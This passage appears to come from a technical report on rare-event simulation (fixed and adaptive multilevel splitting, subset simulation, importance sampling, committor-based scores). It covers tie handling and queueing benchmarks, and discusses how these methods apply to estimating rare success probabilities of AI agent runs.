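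The result assumes a Markov process with continuous paths and a score that changes continuously. An agent advances in jumps, so the numbers are only a guide for agent tasks. For agents, a weaker bound holds, which is that fixed effort can't have a larger variance than a single naive run, however bad the score. The fixed-effort estimate is a product of fractions, so it lies between 0 and 1, and any unbiased estimate in that range has a variance of at most p(1-p), the variance of a single naive run.

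### Comparison with importance sampling

Importance sampling, the main alternative to splitting, has no such protection. It changes the probabilities in the simulation to make the rare event more common, then corrects for the change by giving each run a weight equal to its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the changed one. The estimate is still right on average, but the weights have no upper limit.

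Suppose that after each command a run continues with probability 1/2, and the simulation lowers this to 1/5 to favour short runs. Each continuation multiplies the weight by 2.5 and the squared weight by 6.25. A continuation has probability 1/5 in the simulation, so the contribution of long runs to the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 with every command. If runs can go on indefinitely and long runs can succeed, the variance is infinite. With a limit of 200 commands, the average squared weight is finite but larger than 10^19. An evaluator might never see the long runs that cause this, and would then get wrong results that look stable.

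Glasserman and colleagues warn that an arbitrary change of probabilities may lead to infinite variance even when it makes the event more frequent. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, even carefully designed changes based on large deviations theory, which studies the most likely ways for a rare event to happen, can do much worse than naive Monte Carlo if there are two or more such ways. *Relative Entropy Methods for the Approximation of Reactive Trajectories* (2025) uses an approximate committor to change the probabilities. The method worked well on a simple test problem, but the paper leaves open whether the variance is always finite.

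Importance sampling with a good change of probabilities can be more efficient than splitting, as Garvels and colleagues found for a pair of queues. Splitting is safer when nobody knows the process well, because a bad importance function can waste nearly all the computation but can't make the variance unbounded.

### The circularity

The committor, which is the ideal score, equals p at the starting state, so knowing it would already give p. Cérou and colleagues describe finding the committor as much harder than estimating p, because it requires solving an equation over all states rather than finding one number.

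Estimating the committor directly at each state has the same computational burden as naive Monte Carlo. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) calculate in *Approximating committor functions* that the number of trials needed at a state is on the order of one divided by the committor's value there.

Garvels and colleagues approximate the committor by running the process backwards from the rare event. Their method applies to a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is known, meaning the long-run fraction of time π(i) that it spends in each state i. If the chain moves from j to i with probability P(j,i), the reversed chain moves from i to j with probability π(j)P(j,i)/π(i). Multiplying these along a path shows that

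P(forward path from x to b) = P(the same path reversed, from b to x) × π(b)/π(x).

The method has four steps:

1. Start many reversed runs in the target set, and run each one until it returns to the starting region.
2. For each state x, note which reversed runs reached it without going back to the target set first.
3. Give each of those runs the value π(b)/π(x), where b is the state it started from, and give the others zero.
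4. Use the average value as the estimated committor of x, and its logarithm as the score.

Each reversed run starts at the rare event, so the simulation doesn't have to produce the event first, and a single batch gives estimates for many states.

The reversed runs should start from the states where successful forward runs enter the target set, in the right proportions, but these are usually unknown. Garvels and colleagues instead use the stationary distribution on the border of the target set, or the few successes from a rough splitting run. Either choice makes the estimated committor somewhat wrong, so they use it as the score for a separate splitting experiment, where errors in the score affect only the variance, rather than as an estimate of p. With three queues, the committor estimates were so noisy that the score jumped erratically along a run, and they had to smooth the estimates.

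L'Ecuyer and colleagues expect the method to have limited use for large and complicated models. It doesn't seem usable for agents, because a language model assigns probabilities to the next command given the conversation so far, but nobody knows how to sample an earlier conversation given that the task was eventually solved.

A more widely applicable approach is to improve the score in rounds. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a 1984 proposal by Booth and Hendricks to divide the states into regions and score each region by the fraction of runs that succeed after entering it. A better score produces more successes in the next round, which improve the estimates further. *Automated adaptive multilevel splitting* (Menesch, Taimre and Vaisman, 2023) starts with an easier version of the problem, in which the event isn't rare, and uses the runs from each version to build a score for a harder one.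 Other researchers train neural networks to approximate the committor, mainly for molecular simulation.

### Why an approximate ordering can be enough

These approximations can work because splitting needs only the order in which the committor would rank the states, not the committor's values. Mistakes in that order add little variance unless they put states with very different committor values on the same level. The score can also be wrong by a factor of 1,000 everywhere, as long as the levels are rescaled by the same factor.

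The integral of 1 + 2v(x) shows how much confusion an evaluator can afford. The table below uses p = 10^-4 and N = 1,000, and assumes that the score mixes entry states in the same way at every level. (Near success the committor can't vary as much, since it can't exceed 1, and the calculation uses the largest possible v there.)

| Entry states at each level | v | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0 | 10% |
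| Half have 19 times the committor of the rest | 0.81 | 15% |
| Half are dead ends | 1 | 16% |
| 90% are dead ends | 9 | 38% |
| 99% are dead ends | 99 | 105% |

If states with committors of 1.9% and 0.1% are equally common, a score that doesn't distinguish them raises the standard error only from 10% to 15%. Even when nine out of ten entry states at a level are dead ends, splitting has a much smaller error than naive Monte Carlo, which has an error of 99% for the same number of starts. The advantage disappears when 99% are dead ends. The error becomes large when a small minority of entry states accounts for most of the chance of success, because a limited number of runs may miss them.

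An evaluator who wants to improve a milestone count should first look for features that separate rare good states from common bad ones. Distinguishing between states with similar prospects helps much less. For example, adding the remaining budget to the score would be important if only a few runs reached milestone 2 with enough commands left to finish, but it would change very little if nearly all of them did.

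Dean and Dupuis give a more formal condition for fixed splitting. They study problems in which p shrinks exponentially as some parameter grows, such as the size of a queue's buffer. In that limit, the exponential rate at which the committor shrinks satisfies a differential equation. A *subsolution* is a function that satisfies the equation with an inequality in place of the equality, so there are many subsolutions but only one exact rate. Dean and Dupuis prove that the number of copies grows more slowly than exponentially if and only if a certain multiple of the importance function is a subsolution. The subsolution then also determines how fast the variance grows. An evaluator can therefore keep the number of copies from growing exponentially without knowing the committor, although a poor subsolution may still give a large variance.

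The approximation also doesn't have to be good everywhere. Pigeon and colleagues note that successful paths visit only a small part of the possible states, and that the committor doesn't need to be precise elsewhere. For splitting, though, the score must be low enough in the dead ends that runs commonly enter. Successful runs contain no examples of dead ends, so a score fitted only to them may rank dead ends as highly as the states that lead to success.

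## Thresholds chosen from the runs themselves

The best levels have roughly equal conditional probabilities, but an evaluator needs the experiment to estimate those probabilities. Adaptive multilevel splitting therefore lets the runs finish first, then places the levels according to how far they got. Bréhier and colleagues credit the method to Cérou and Guyader, who published it in 2007.

### The algorithm

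The evaluator chooses a score, a number of runs N, and a number k of runs to discard in each round. After following N runs to success or failure, the evaluator repeats these steps:

1. Score every run by the highest value it has reached.
2. Set the level at the kth lowest of these N scores. Stop if this is already the score of a success.
3. Discard every run whose highest score is at or below the level. If no runs tie, there are exactly k of them.
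4. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a survivor picked at random. The copy shares the survivor's history up to the first state with a score above the level. From there it continues independently to success or failure.
5. Multiply the estimate, which starts at 1, by (1 - k/N).

When the rounds end, the evaluator multiplies the estimate by the fraction of the N runs that have succeeded.

In a small example with N = 4 and k = 2, the progress score goes from 0 to 10, and a run scores 10 only if it solves the task.

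| Round | Highest scores of the four runs | Level | Estimate after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, 3.4, 5.0, 6.2 | 3.4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4.4, 5.0, 6.2, 7.5 | 5.0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5.8, 6.2, 7.5, 10 | 6.2 | 1/8 |
| End | 7.5, 10, 10, 10 | none | 1/8 × 3/4 ≈ 0.094 |

In round 1 the second-lowest score is 3.4, so the evaluator discards the runs that reached 2.1 and 3.4. Suppose the random draw picks the run that reached 6.2 as the first parent, and that this run first exceeded 3.4 at its 40th command. The copy starts from the state after that command and gets as far as 4.4. The other copy has the run that reached 5.0 as its parent and overtakes it, reaching 7.5. After round 3 the second-lowest score is 10, so the procedure stops. Three of the four runs have succeeded, and the estimate is 3/32. (Four runs are far too few for a real estimate.)

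Each round removes the same share of the runs, so the levels end up close together where progress is difficult and far apart where it is easy, without anyone having to know beforehand which part of the task is hard. With N = 1,000 runs, k = 100 removed per round and equally promising entry states, the true chance of getting from one level to the next averages about 0.90 and is rarely more than 0.02 away from that.

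The choice of k affects waiting time more than accuracy. For p = 10^-4 and N = 1,000, discarding one run at a time (k = 1) takes about 9,200 sequential rounds and gives a standard error of 9.6% at best. Raising k to 100 reduces this to about 87 rounds with an error of 9.9%, and raising it to 500 reduces it to about 13 rounds with an error of 11.5%. An evaluator whose agent runs take hours would probably prefer a large k, because all the copies in a round can run at the same time.

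### Subset simulation

Engineers use a closely related method, subset simulation, to estimate the probability that a structure fails, for example under a random earthquake load. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* treats subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as the same method, but the usual implementations differ in how they make copies and exactly where they put the level.

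Subset simulation fixes the conditional probability p_0, often at 0.1, and derives each threshold from it. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) recommends a p_0 that is neither too small nor too large, but the exact value isn't critical. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) shows that any p_0 from 0.1 to 0.3 is about as efficient as the best value. That range includes 0.20, the optimum for fixed splitting when every start takes the same amount of computation.

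With 1,000 samples and p_0 = 0.1, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st highest responses. Each of the 100 samples above it starts a Markov chain. At each step, the algorithm makes a small random change to the load, keeps the changed load if the response is still above the threshold, and otherwise repeats the old one. Taking ten samples from each chain brings the total back to 1,000. Successive samples in a chain are similar, so they provide less information than independent ones, and Zuev and colleagues devote much of their paper to choosing the size of the changes.

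This works for a load that the engineer can write as a list of random numbers and alter slightly. An agent run could in principle be written the same way, since random numbers determine which words the model picks. But changing an early number would usually change everything after it, and the new run might not come close to the old one's score. Restarting from a saved state seems more practical for agents.

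### What the unbiasedness theorem requires

Bréhier and colleagues prove that the adaptive estimate is unbiased for any importance function, any number of runs N, and any k from 1 to N-1. Earlier proofs covered only the idealised case in which the score is the committor. The new theorem applies to discrete-time Markov chains, and an agent's run is one if the agent's state includes everything that affects the next command. The score must also put every success above the last level, and the procedure must end after a finite number of rounds. It always does if the score has finitely many possible values, because the level rises every round.

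The condition that is easiest to violate is that the evaluator's choice of level may depend only on what the runs did up to that level. Setting the level at the kth lowest score meets this condition, because the evaluator needs to know only that the survivors got past it, not how much further they went. What a survivor did after crossing is therefore still a fair sample of what can happen from its entry state.

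Under the same condition, the score can use a run's whole history up to the present, including the number of commands used, but not later events. Suppose a model reads each finished transcript and lowers the score of an early step because it led to trouble 100 commands later. Using those scores to select survivors would mean selecting them by their outcomes, and the theorem would no longer apply.

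The theorem gives an unbiased estimate of the success probability and of any other bounded quantity averaged over all runs, such as the chance that a run succeeds by a particular route. An average over successful runs only, such as the mean number of commands they took, is estimated by a ratio of two such estimates. This ratio is generally biased when N is small, but the bias disappears as N grows.

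The estimate is unbiased at every N, so the evaluator can average many small experiments. Bréhier and colleagues recommend this over running a few large ones because independent experiments can run in parallel. If a method is biased at small N, averaging doesn't remove the bias, because every experiment has it.

Subset simulation has such a bias. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, notes that fixing p_0 and estimating the matching threshold gives a biased result, while using the kth lowest score with the factor 1 - k/N does not. The version that Zuev and colleagues describe puts the threshold halfway between the best discarded sample and the worst survivor, so the threshold depends on how far that survivor scored above the discarded sample. If the later sampling were perfect and the score continuous, each threshold would raise the estimate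 by a factor of s/(s - 1/2) on average, where s is the number of survivors. The increase per threshold is 0.5% with 100 survivors, which is negligible next to the standard error, but 20% with three survivors from 30 samples.

### Runs that tie

With a continuous process and a suitable score, two runs never have the same highest score. Cérou and colleagues assume that the process has continuous paths and that a run reaching any level immediately goes above it, but agents meet neither condition. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) points out that Markov chains produce ties with positive probability, so the algorithm has to allow for them.

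Ties can arise even if the score has many decimal places. A survivor may jump past the level with one command and never score higher. A copy of it starts from the state after that command, and if the copy never scores higher either, both runs have the same highest score. After several rounds, a group of runs may share that score.

The correct treatment is to discard every run at or below the level. If this removes K runs, the factor is 1 - K/N instead of 1 - k/N. Copies must start from a state strictly above the level.

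Mishandling ties can ruin the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues tested a process that drifts towards failure but is occasionally carried to success by random noise. In the harder setting the true probability was about 1.2 × 10^-10, and the correct algorithm reproduced it for every N and k they tried. Two versions that mishandled ties, each with 100 runs and averaged over six million repetitions, gave 6.1 × 10^-11 and 1.4 × 10^-12, the second too low by a factor of about 86. They had chosen a large time step to make ties common, and they note that the bias disappears as the step shrinks.

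An evaluator can't shrink the steps between milestones. Suppose 90 of 100 runs stop at the same milestone and ten go further, so the correct factor is 0.1. If the evaluator discards the 90 one at a time and multiplies by 0.99 each time, it gets 0.99^90, or about 0.40. Over four such milestones, the estimate would be about 270 times too high.

Restarting the copies at the milestone itself, instead of from a state beyond it, causes the opposite error. Nine out of ten copies then get stuck again, so clearing the milestone takes about 900 discards instead of 90, and the factor becomes 0.99^900, or about 0.0001. Walter's corrected factor for this version is (N-1)/(N-1+r), where r is the number of discards at the same value. Here it equals 99/999, or about 0.1.

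More runs would not remove either error. With 1,000 runs instead of 100, the two wrong factors would still be about 0.40 and 0.0001. Mistakes with ties are therefore more dangerous than the small-sample bias of subset simulation, which shrinks as the number of survivors grows.

### Milestone counts as scores

The milestone count in the software task takes only the values 0 to 4. If the evaluator starts 1,000 runs with k = 1, about 900 finish tied at a score of 0. The algorithm sets the level at 0, discards all 900, and starts the copies from the entry states at milestone 1. The later rounds do the same at milestones 2, 3 and 4. Milestone 4 is success, so only four cuts are possible, and an evaluator using fixed levels would have made the same ones.

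Adaptation therefore can't fix a bad milestone sequence. In the sequence with three easy milestones, each easy milestone has a conditional probability of 0.9 and the last stage has a probability of 0.000137. With k = 1, the algorithm replaces about 100 runs at each easy milestone, and all 1,000 then attempt the last stage. Usually none succeeds, so every run has a score of 3 and there is no run above that level to copy. Bréhier and colleagues call this extinction. The estimate is then zero, as it usually is with fixed levels.

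A larger k only reduces the number of cuts. With k = 500, the 500th lowest score is already 3 in the first round, so the algorithm skips the easy milestones and makes a single cut between 3 and 4. This amounts to naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 runs.

Breaking ties at random doesn't divide the hard stage either. Walter attaches an independent random number between 0 and 1 to each sample to order samples with equal scores. The estimate then has the same small relative variance as with a continuous score, about (-ln p)/N. However, the method must draw new samples until every run has crossed the gap, which takes about 7,300 attempts per run at a probability of 0.000137. Bréhier and colleagues avoid ties with a variant that copies the survivor only up to the state before it crossed the level, then redraws the next step until it lands above the level. Each round removes exactly k runs and extinction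 can't happen, but the redrawing may be slow, and it prevents ties only if two redrawn steps practically never get the same score.

To divide the hard stage, the evaluator needs a score whose intermediate values help predict the chance of success. In the software task, this might be the share of hidden tests that the modified program passes. If programs that pass more tests are closer to passing all of them, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many tests should make up a level. With k = 500 and enough distinct scores, the algorithm would place about 13 cuts, nearly all inside the hard stage. The standard error with 1,000 runs would then be about 12% at best, compared with about 270% for the milestones alone.

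Adding decimals to the score helps only if they track progress toward a fix. An evaluator could break ties by the number of files the agent has opened, and the algorithm would then find many levels between 3 and 4. But copying the runs that opened the most files wouldn't bring the agent closer to a fix unless opening files happens to help.

### Scores that rank states wrongly

The algorithm adjusts the levels to the score but doesn't change how the score ranks the runs. If a promising run has a low score, the algorithm discards it in an early round, and placing the level more precisely doesn't prevent that.

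*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) illustrates this with a test function designed to mislead the method. Near the typical inputs, the function rises fastest in one direction, but further out it rises faster in another, where the most likely failures lie. Selecting samples for high early values therefore tends to lead the search in the wrong direction. Over 100 repetitions of subset simulation, the estimates formed two separate clusters instead of one around the true value. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) criticizes subset simulation more generally for extrapolating from its first samples. The method works properly only if the failure regions satisfy certain assumptions about their structure. These assumptions are easy to overlook, and Breitung calls for methods to check them.

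Bréhier and colleagues found the same weakness in a two-dimensional process that could reach its target through an upper or a lower channel. When they scored runs by horizontal position, nearly all the copies went through the lower channel, even though most of the true probability lay in the upper one. In one setting, about one experiment in 2,000 had all its successes in the upper channel, and those experiments accounted for about four fifths of the average estimate. A typical experiment gave an estimate about a third of the true value.

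Ranking agent runs by their highest score so far can also reward misleading progress. If a run's score jumps briefly because the agent printed something that looks like a solution, the run keeps its high rank even if the score drops at the next command. Copies may then start from the misleading state, which wastes runs and increases the variance but doesn't bias the estimate.

Correcting the ranking requires changing the score between experiments. Pigeon and colleagues alternate between running adaptive splitting, with their current approximation of the committor as the score, and training a neural network on the resulting paths to improve that approximation.

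### Setting the levels in a pilot

An evaluator can also use the adaptive algorithm only to place the levels. The evaluator runs it in a small pilot experiment, freezes the resulting levels, and then estimates p by fixed effort with a separate set of runs. The pilot doesn't have to be accurate. With 100 runs and the best 20 surviving each round, most levels would have true conditional probabilities between about 0.13 and 0.29, assuming equally promising entry states. This unevenness adds only a few percent to the variance. For p = 10^-4, the pilot would take about 500 runs in total.

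Leaving the pilot runs out of the final estimate keeps it unbiased, as with a pilot for the allocation. The evaluator can then round the levels, put them at midpoints, move them by hand, or refit the score to the pilot data. Ties no longer matter, because the evaluator counts the runs that reach each level.

Setting the levels in the final experiment avoids a pilot, and every run counts towards the estimate. But it requires more storage, because the evaluator doesn't know the next level until the runs have finished. To restart a copy from the right state, the evaluator must have saved the agent's full state each time the score reached a new high. That is at most four states per run with a milestone count, but a fine-grained score could require saving a state after most of the 200 commands. Frozen levels require only one saved state per level, and a run can stop as soon as it reaches the next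 level.

If the score is a milestone count, a pilot can't improve the placement of the levels, but it can show where most of the runs get stuck. For a finer score, freezing the levels after a pilot is probably safer, especially if each saved state includes a disk image. This takes a modest amount of extra computation, and the result doesn't depend on handling every tie correctly.

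## Tests on queues and small random processes

For a small queueing network, a computer can calculate the true probability of a rare event even when it is as low as 10^-50. Researchers can therefore run splitting with several scores on the same network and measure each estimate's error. They can also compare the results with asymptotic theory, which describes how a method behaves as the event becomes rarer.

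### Models in which splitting is asymptotically optimal

Suppose p shrinks like e^(-γn) as n grows, where n might be the length a queue has to reach. Splitting is *asymptotically optimal* if the mean square of its estimate, multiplied by the expected work, shrinks like e^(-2γn). No unbiased method can do better, because the mean square is never less than p². The mean square of a single naive run is p, which shrinks at half that exponential rate. The definition considers only exponential rates, so a method whose variance is always 1,000 times the ideal, or whose work grows like n², still counts as optimal.

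With one entry state per level, splitting meets this standard if it splits each arrival into about 1/p_k copies. Glasserman and colleagues prove that it can also do so with several entry states per level. The number of entry states must stay bounded, and the probabilities of moving from each entry state at one level to each entry state at the next must be the same at every level or approach fixed values. One example is a queue that serves one customer per time step and receives customers in small batches. A batch can carry the queue only a few customers past a level, so the queue can enter each level in only a few states.

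For example, suppose runs enter every level in either a good state or a poor one. From a good state, a run enters the next level in a good state with probability 0.1 and in a poor state with probability 0.2. From a poor state, both probabilities are half as large. One third of the arrivals at every level are then good, so the average chance of passing a level is 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.2, and the right number of copies is five. In general, this average is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Good states have twice the committor of poor ones at every level, so v_k is always 0.125. The mixture makes each level slightly noisier, but the added noise per level doesn't increase with the number of levels.

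In *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) describe these as models in which an event can become rare along essentially one dimension. They show that with more dimensions, the correct number of copies is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The levels must also agree with the most likely path to the rare event. If runs that reach the rare event usually enter a level near some state, then runs that merely reach the level must usually enter it near that state too.

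### Two queues in a row

Their test case is a pair of queues. Customers arrive at queue 1 at an average rate of one per unit of time and, once served, join queue 2. Server 1 can handle two customers per unit of time, and server 2 three. The rare event is that both queues hold n customers at the same moment before the network empties. In the long run, each extra customer in queue 1 makes a state half as probable, and each extra customer in queue 2 makes it a third as probable. The probability of the event therefore falls about sixfold whenever n rises by one.

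The event happens exactly when the shorter queue reaches n, but the length of the shorter queue is a poor score because the two queues don't grow together on the usual path to the event. Running the network backwards from 30 customers in each queue shows this path. In reverse, queue 2 loses two customers per unit of time and queue 1 gains one, so queue 2 is empty after 15 units of time, when queue 1 holds 45. Forwards, queue 1 first builds up to about 45 customers while queue 2 stays short, and then queue 2 fills as queue 1 drains to 30. The score stays near zero throughout the first phase, which accounts for more than half of the difficulty on a logarithmic scale.

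When a run enters the level at which the shorter queue reaches 10, it typically has about 10 customers in each queue. A run that goes on to succeed typically has 40 in queue 1 and 10 in queue 2 at this level, a state about 2^30, or a billion, times rarer. Nearly all the copies therefore start with about 10 customers in each queue. Queue 1 still has to grow to about 45, and the 10 customers in queue 2 will usually have left by then.

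Glasserman and colleagues ran this experiment for 16 hours on a workstation, simulating about 12 billion transitions. For large n the estimates were orders of magnitude too low, in one case by five orders of magnitude. They prove that as the event becomes rarer, the probability that no run enters the level in the important states approaches 1, unless the number of runs grows fast enough. When none does, the estimate is only a tiny fraction of the true value. They call this "apparent bias", a term from earlier work on importance sampling.

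They also swapped the two service rates, which makes both queues grow together on the most likely path, so the shorter queue agrees with that path at every level. The estimates were much better, but the relative error still increased with n, and one 99% confidence interval was far from the true value.

Agreement with the most likely path doesn't guarantee asymptotic optimality, because variance depends on the square of the committor. Let P(x) be the chance of entering a level in state x, and q(x) the committor there. Asymptotic optimality requires that P(x)q(x)² not be exponentially larger for an unusual entry state than for the typical one. With the swapped rates, one extra customer in queue 1 makes an entry state about a third as likely but nearly triples its committor, so P(x)q(x)² nearly triples, and several extra customers increase it further. Such states add little to the estimate's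 mean compared with its variance.

Total queue length can also be misleading. With the original rates and n = 30, both queues can reach 30 only if the total reaches 60. The most likely way to reach 60 is with nearly everyone in queue 1, which has probability about 2^-60. The probability of reaching it with 30 in each queue is about 6^-30, which is 190,000 times smaller. Almost all the states sampled at a total of 60 therefore have a long queue 1 and a short queue 2, and few of them lead to the event.

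Whether a score is good depends on the event as well as the system. Total queue length is asymptotically optimal in the same kind of network when the event is the total itself reaching n. Dean and Dupuis tested this case with n = 50, where the true probability is 3.80 × 10^-31. With 20,000 original runs, they estimated 3.71 × 10^-31, with a standard error of about 5%.

### What a subsolution is

Dean and Dupuis's condition explains these results. In fixed splitting, the number of copies made along a path depends on how much the score improves. Suppose a run gets from state x to state y with probability P(x,y). If splitting multiplies the run by M(x,y) along the way, the expected number of runs arriving at y is M(x,y) × P(x,y). To keep this number from growing exponentially, M(x,y) must be at most 1/P(x,y) for every pair of states, apart from slowly growing factors.

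In the limit of large n, P(x,y) shrinks like e^(-nJ(x,y)), where J(x,y) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to y. Dean and Dupuis multiply the score by the logarithm of the number of copies per split, divide it by the spacing between levels, and call the result W̄. (Their score decreases towards the target.) W̄ is a subsolution if it is at most zero in the target set and

W̄(x) - W̄(y) ≤ J(x,y) for all x and y outside the target and failure sets.

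A subsolution is a scaled score in which the progress counted for any part of a path never exceeds that part's difficulty. This holds for all paths, including those that never reach the target.

If the condition fails, the number of copies can grow enormously. When the score is the length of the shorter queue, the correct number of copies for the whole journey is six for each customer added to that queue. A run with 45 customers in queue 1 and none in queue 2 has not been split yet. Its probability of reaching the target is about 1.6 × 10^-10, but splitting multiplies its expected number of successes by 6^30, or about 2 × 10^23, which brings it to about 35 trillion. Only about one original run in 35 trillion reaches that state, so the estimate is still right on average, but an experiment of practical size would almost never include such a run. If it did, the run would have far too many descendants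 to simulate.

The opposite failure, too few surviving copies, can occur when a score satisfies the condition everywhere but understates the event's difficulty. Let W be the true decay rate at the starting state, so that p shrinks like e^(-nW), and let W̄ now be the subsolution's value there. Dean and Dupuis prove that the mean square of the estimate shrinks like e^(-n(W + W̄)) if each copy carries an equal weight. Divided by p², the mean square grows like e^(n(W - W̄)), and this growth disappears only when W̄ equals W.

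When the score is total queue length and n = 30, making two copies per customer keeps the number of runs under control. But this makes only 2^60 copies in all, and the event requires about 6^30, so there is roughly one success for every 190,000 original runs. Making 2.45 copies per customer would supply enough copies, but each original run would then produce, on average, about 190,000 runs with 60 customers in queue 1, nearly all of them useless. The problem is the score, so no number of copies per customer avoids both failures.

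A weighted sum of the queue lengths avoids them. If each customer in queue 1 adds two copies and each customer in queue 2 adds three, the number of copies matches the difficulty along the whole of the most likely path. Dean and Dupuis tested this score with both sets of service rates and n = 30, using 20,000 original runs. They also tested it scaled down by 5%, which makes slightly fewer copies than the theory recommends. The true probability is 2.64 × 10^-23 in every row.

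| Service rates of queues 1 and 2 | Scale of the score | Estimate (× 10^-23) | Standard error (× 10^-23) | Seconds | Largest population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | full | 2.66 | 0.06 | 639 | 3,130 |
| 3 and 2 | 95% | 2.78 | 0.14 | 98 | 477 |
| 2 and 3 | full | 2.68 | 0.13 | 468 | 11,350 |
| 2 and 3 | 95% | 2.32 | 0.20 | 67 | 2,060 |

All four estimates are within about 1.6 standard errors of the true value, including the two for the setting in which the shorter queue had failed badly. The full score is asymptotically optimal but isn't more efficient in practice. Multiplying the time by the squared standard error gives 7.9 for the full score in the third row and 2.7 for the reduced score in the fourth, so the reduced score needs about a third of the computation for the same accuracy. With the other service rates, the two are nearly equal. The theory allows the population to grow,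 provided it grows slower than exponentially, but that growth still takes computing time.

Dean and Dupuis also tested queues whose service rates switch at random between two regimes. Their score depends on the queue lengths but not on the current regime, yet for a probability of 1.30 × 10^-21 the estimate was 1.27 × 10^-21, with a standard error of about 5%. A score can leave out part of the state if that part changes the committor by a factor that stays bounded as the event becomes rarer. Queue 1 has to be included because its influence grows with n.

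### What a better score saves

Garvels and colleagues measured the cost of a natural score directly. Their event is that the second of two queues reaches a given length before it empties, and the natural score is the length of that queue. When the first queue is the bottleneck, successful runs again begin with a build-up in queue 1, which this score doesn't register at all. For two queues, they could calculate the committor numerically and use it to build a near-optimal score. (It isn't exactly optimal, because a queue length is a whole number and the levels have to be rounded.)

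Their measure of efficiency is computing time multiplied by the squared relative error, so lower values are better. Across nine settings, with probabilities from about 10^-24 to 10^-52, the natural score's value was 33 to 9,200 times the near-optimal score's, with a median ratio of about 320. The paper's text gives a typical range of 2 to 200, which doesn't match its table.

The ratios in the table may even be too low. In the setting with the smallest ratio, 33, the natural score gave an estimate of 2.17 × 10^-48 with a reported relative error of 4%, while the near-optimal score gave 2.49 × 10^-48 with an error of 2%. The estimates differ by more than three standard errors, which is the usual sign of apparent bias, so the natural score's reported error is probably too small.

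Garvels and colleagues estimated another score by running the queues backwards, and it achieved much of the gain. In the same nine settings, it was about 7 to 1,150 times as efficient as the natural score, but between 2 and 33 times less efficient than the score based on the calculated committor.

With three queues they could no longer calculate the committor, so they compared only the estimated score with the natural one. The estimated score was about 8 times as efficient for a probability of 1.2 × 10^-7 and about 370 times as efficient for 5 × 10^-15, although they consider the natural score's result unreliable in the second case. A poor score therefore reduces efficiency much less when the event is only moderately rare.

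### A particle with two routes

Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, tested scores on the adaptive algorithm. They simulated a particle that random noise pushes around a landscape with two deep wells. The particle starts near one well, and the rare event is that it reaches the other before falling back. It can take a short, direct route over a pass of height 2.6, or a detour through a third, shallow well over a lower pass of height 2.32. When the noise is strong, most successful runs take the direct route. As the noise weakens, the height of the pass matters more, and most successful runs take the detour instead. The change happens at a β of about 5, where a larger β means weaker noise.

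The test compared three scores. The first is linear and equals the particle's horizontal position. The second is a distance from the starting well that gives some weight to vertical position, because the detour lies above the direct route. The third is the committor, computed by solving its equation on a grid.

The linear score has the same defect as the shorter queue. The hard part of the detour is a climb that barely moves the particle sideways, so a particle at the top of the first pass scores only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the noise is weak, the committor is already about one half in the shallow well just beyond that pass. Particles on the direct route can have the same score but a much lower chance of reaching the target, and when the noise is weak the algorithm mostly copies those.

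Rolland and Simonnet divided the measured variance by the value that theory predicts for an ideal score. With the committor, this ratio stayed close to 1 throughout. With the linear score, it was far larger and peaked around the switch between routes. The size of the peak didn't depend on the number of runs, which they raised to 50,000. A second landscape, with two identical routes, produced no such peak, so having two routes isn't enough to cause the problem. It arises when the score ranks states on one route too low.

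Beyond the switch, the typical estimate with the linear score was too low by more than a factor of ten and matched the probability of success by the direct route alone. This doesn't contradict the proof that a careful implementation is unbiased, because Rolland and Simonnet averaged something close to the logarithm of the estimate, which reflects typical experiments. At the weakest noise levels, the measured variance fell back to its ideal value because the detour appeared in almost no experiment, so nearly all of them gave similar estimates that were too low. A small spread between repeated experiments is therefore not evidence of a good score.

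The average duration of successful runs converged even more slowly. The linear score produced too few runs that take the detour, and those runs wait a long time in the shallow well. More runs helped, but a simplified three-state model suggests that the number of runs would have to grow exponentially with β to keep the same accuracy. The committor gave the expected durations.

The second score mostly behaved well with large populations, although its variance rose slowly as the event became rarer. But with only 100 runs at β = 5, it was the worst of the three. Rolland and Simonnet measured the spread in the number of rounds, scaled so that theory predicts 1, and found 1.6 for the committor, 3.9 for the linear score and 10.7 for the second score. An evaluator with only 100 agent runs can't assume that a more sensible score will give steadier results.

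### Scores derived from a formal model

These researchers designed their scores by hand or computed them from the committor. In statistical model checking, which uses simulation to estimate how often a formally described system violates a requirement, a program can build the score from the system's description. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* does this with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures bring down a system. For example, if a plant stops only when all three of its pumps are broken, the program could use the number of broken pumps as the score.

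An automatic score saves expert work, but its quality is limited by the information it uses. In the two-queue example, the structure of the event suggests that both queues should grow to 30. The arrival and service rates are needed to see that queue 1 should first grow to 45. For an agent, the evaluator's own list of milestones is usually the only formal description from which a program could derive even the structural score.

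### How far the results apply to agents

Researchers could find good scores for the tested systems because these systems have at most three dimensions and their rules are known exactly. Rolland and Simonnet say that computing the committor directly is feasible only up to about three dimensions. An agent's state has far more dimensions, so an evaluator can't solve for the committor on a grid or derive a weighted sum from known rates.

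Agent tasks also lack a parameter like n or β that makes the event steadily rarer while the process stays the same. An evaluator could lower the limit of 200 commands or make the bug harder to find, but successful runs might then use a different approach, and log p might not fall at a steady rate. Asymptotic optimality has no clear meaning for a single task with a single success probability. Even where its meaning is clear, constant factors would matter to an evaluator limited to a few thousand runs.

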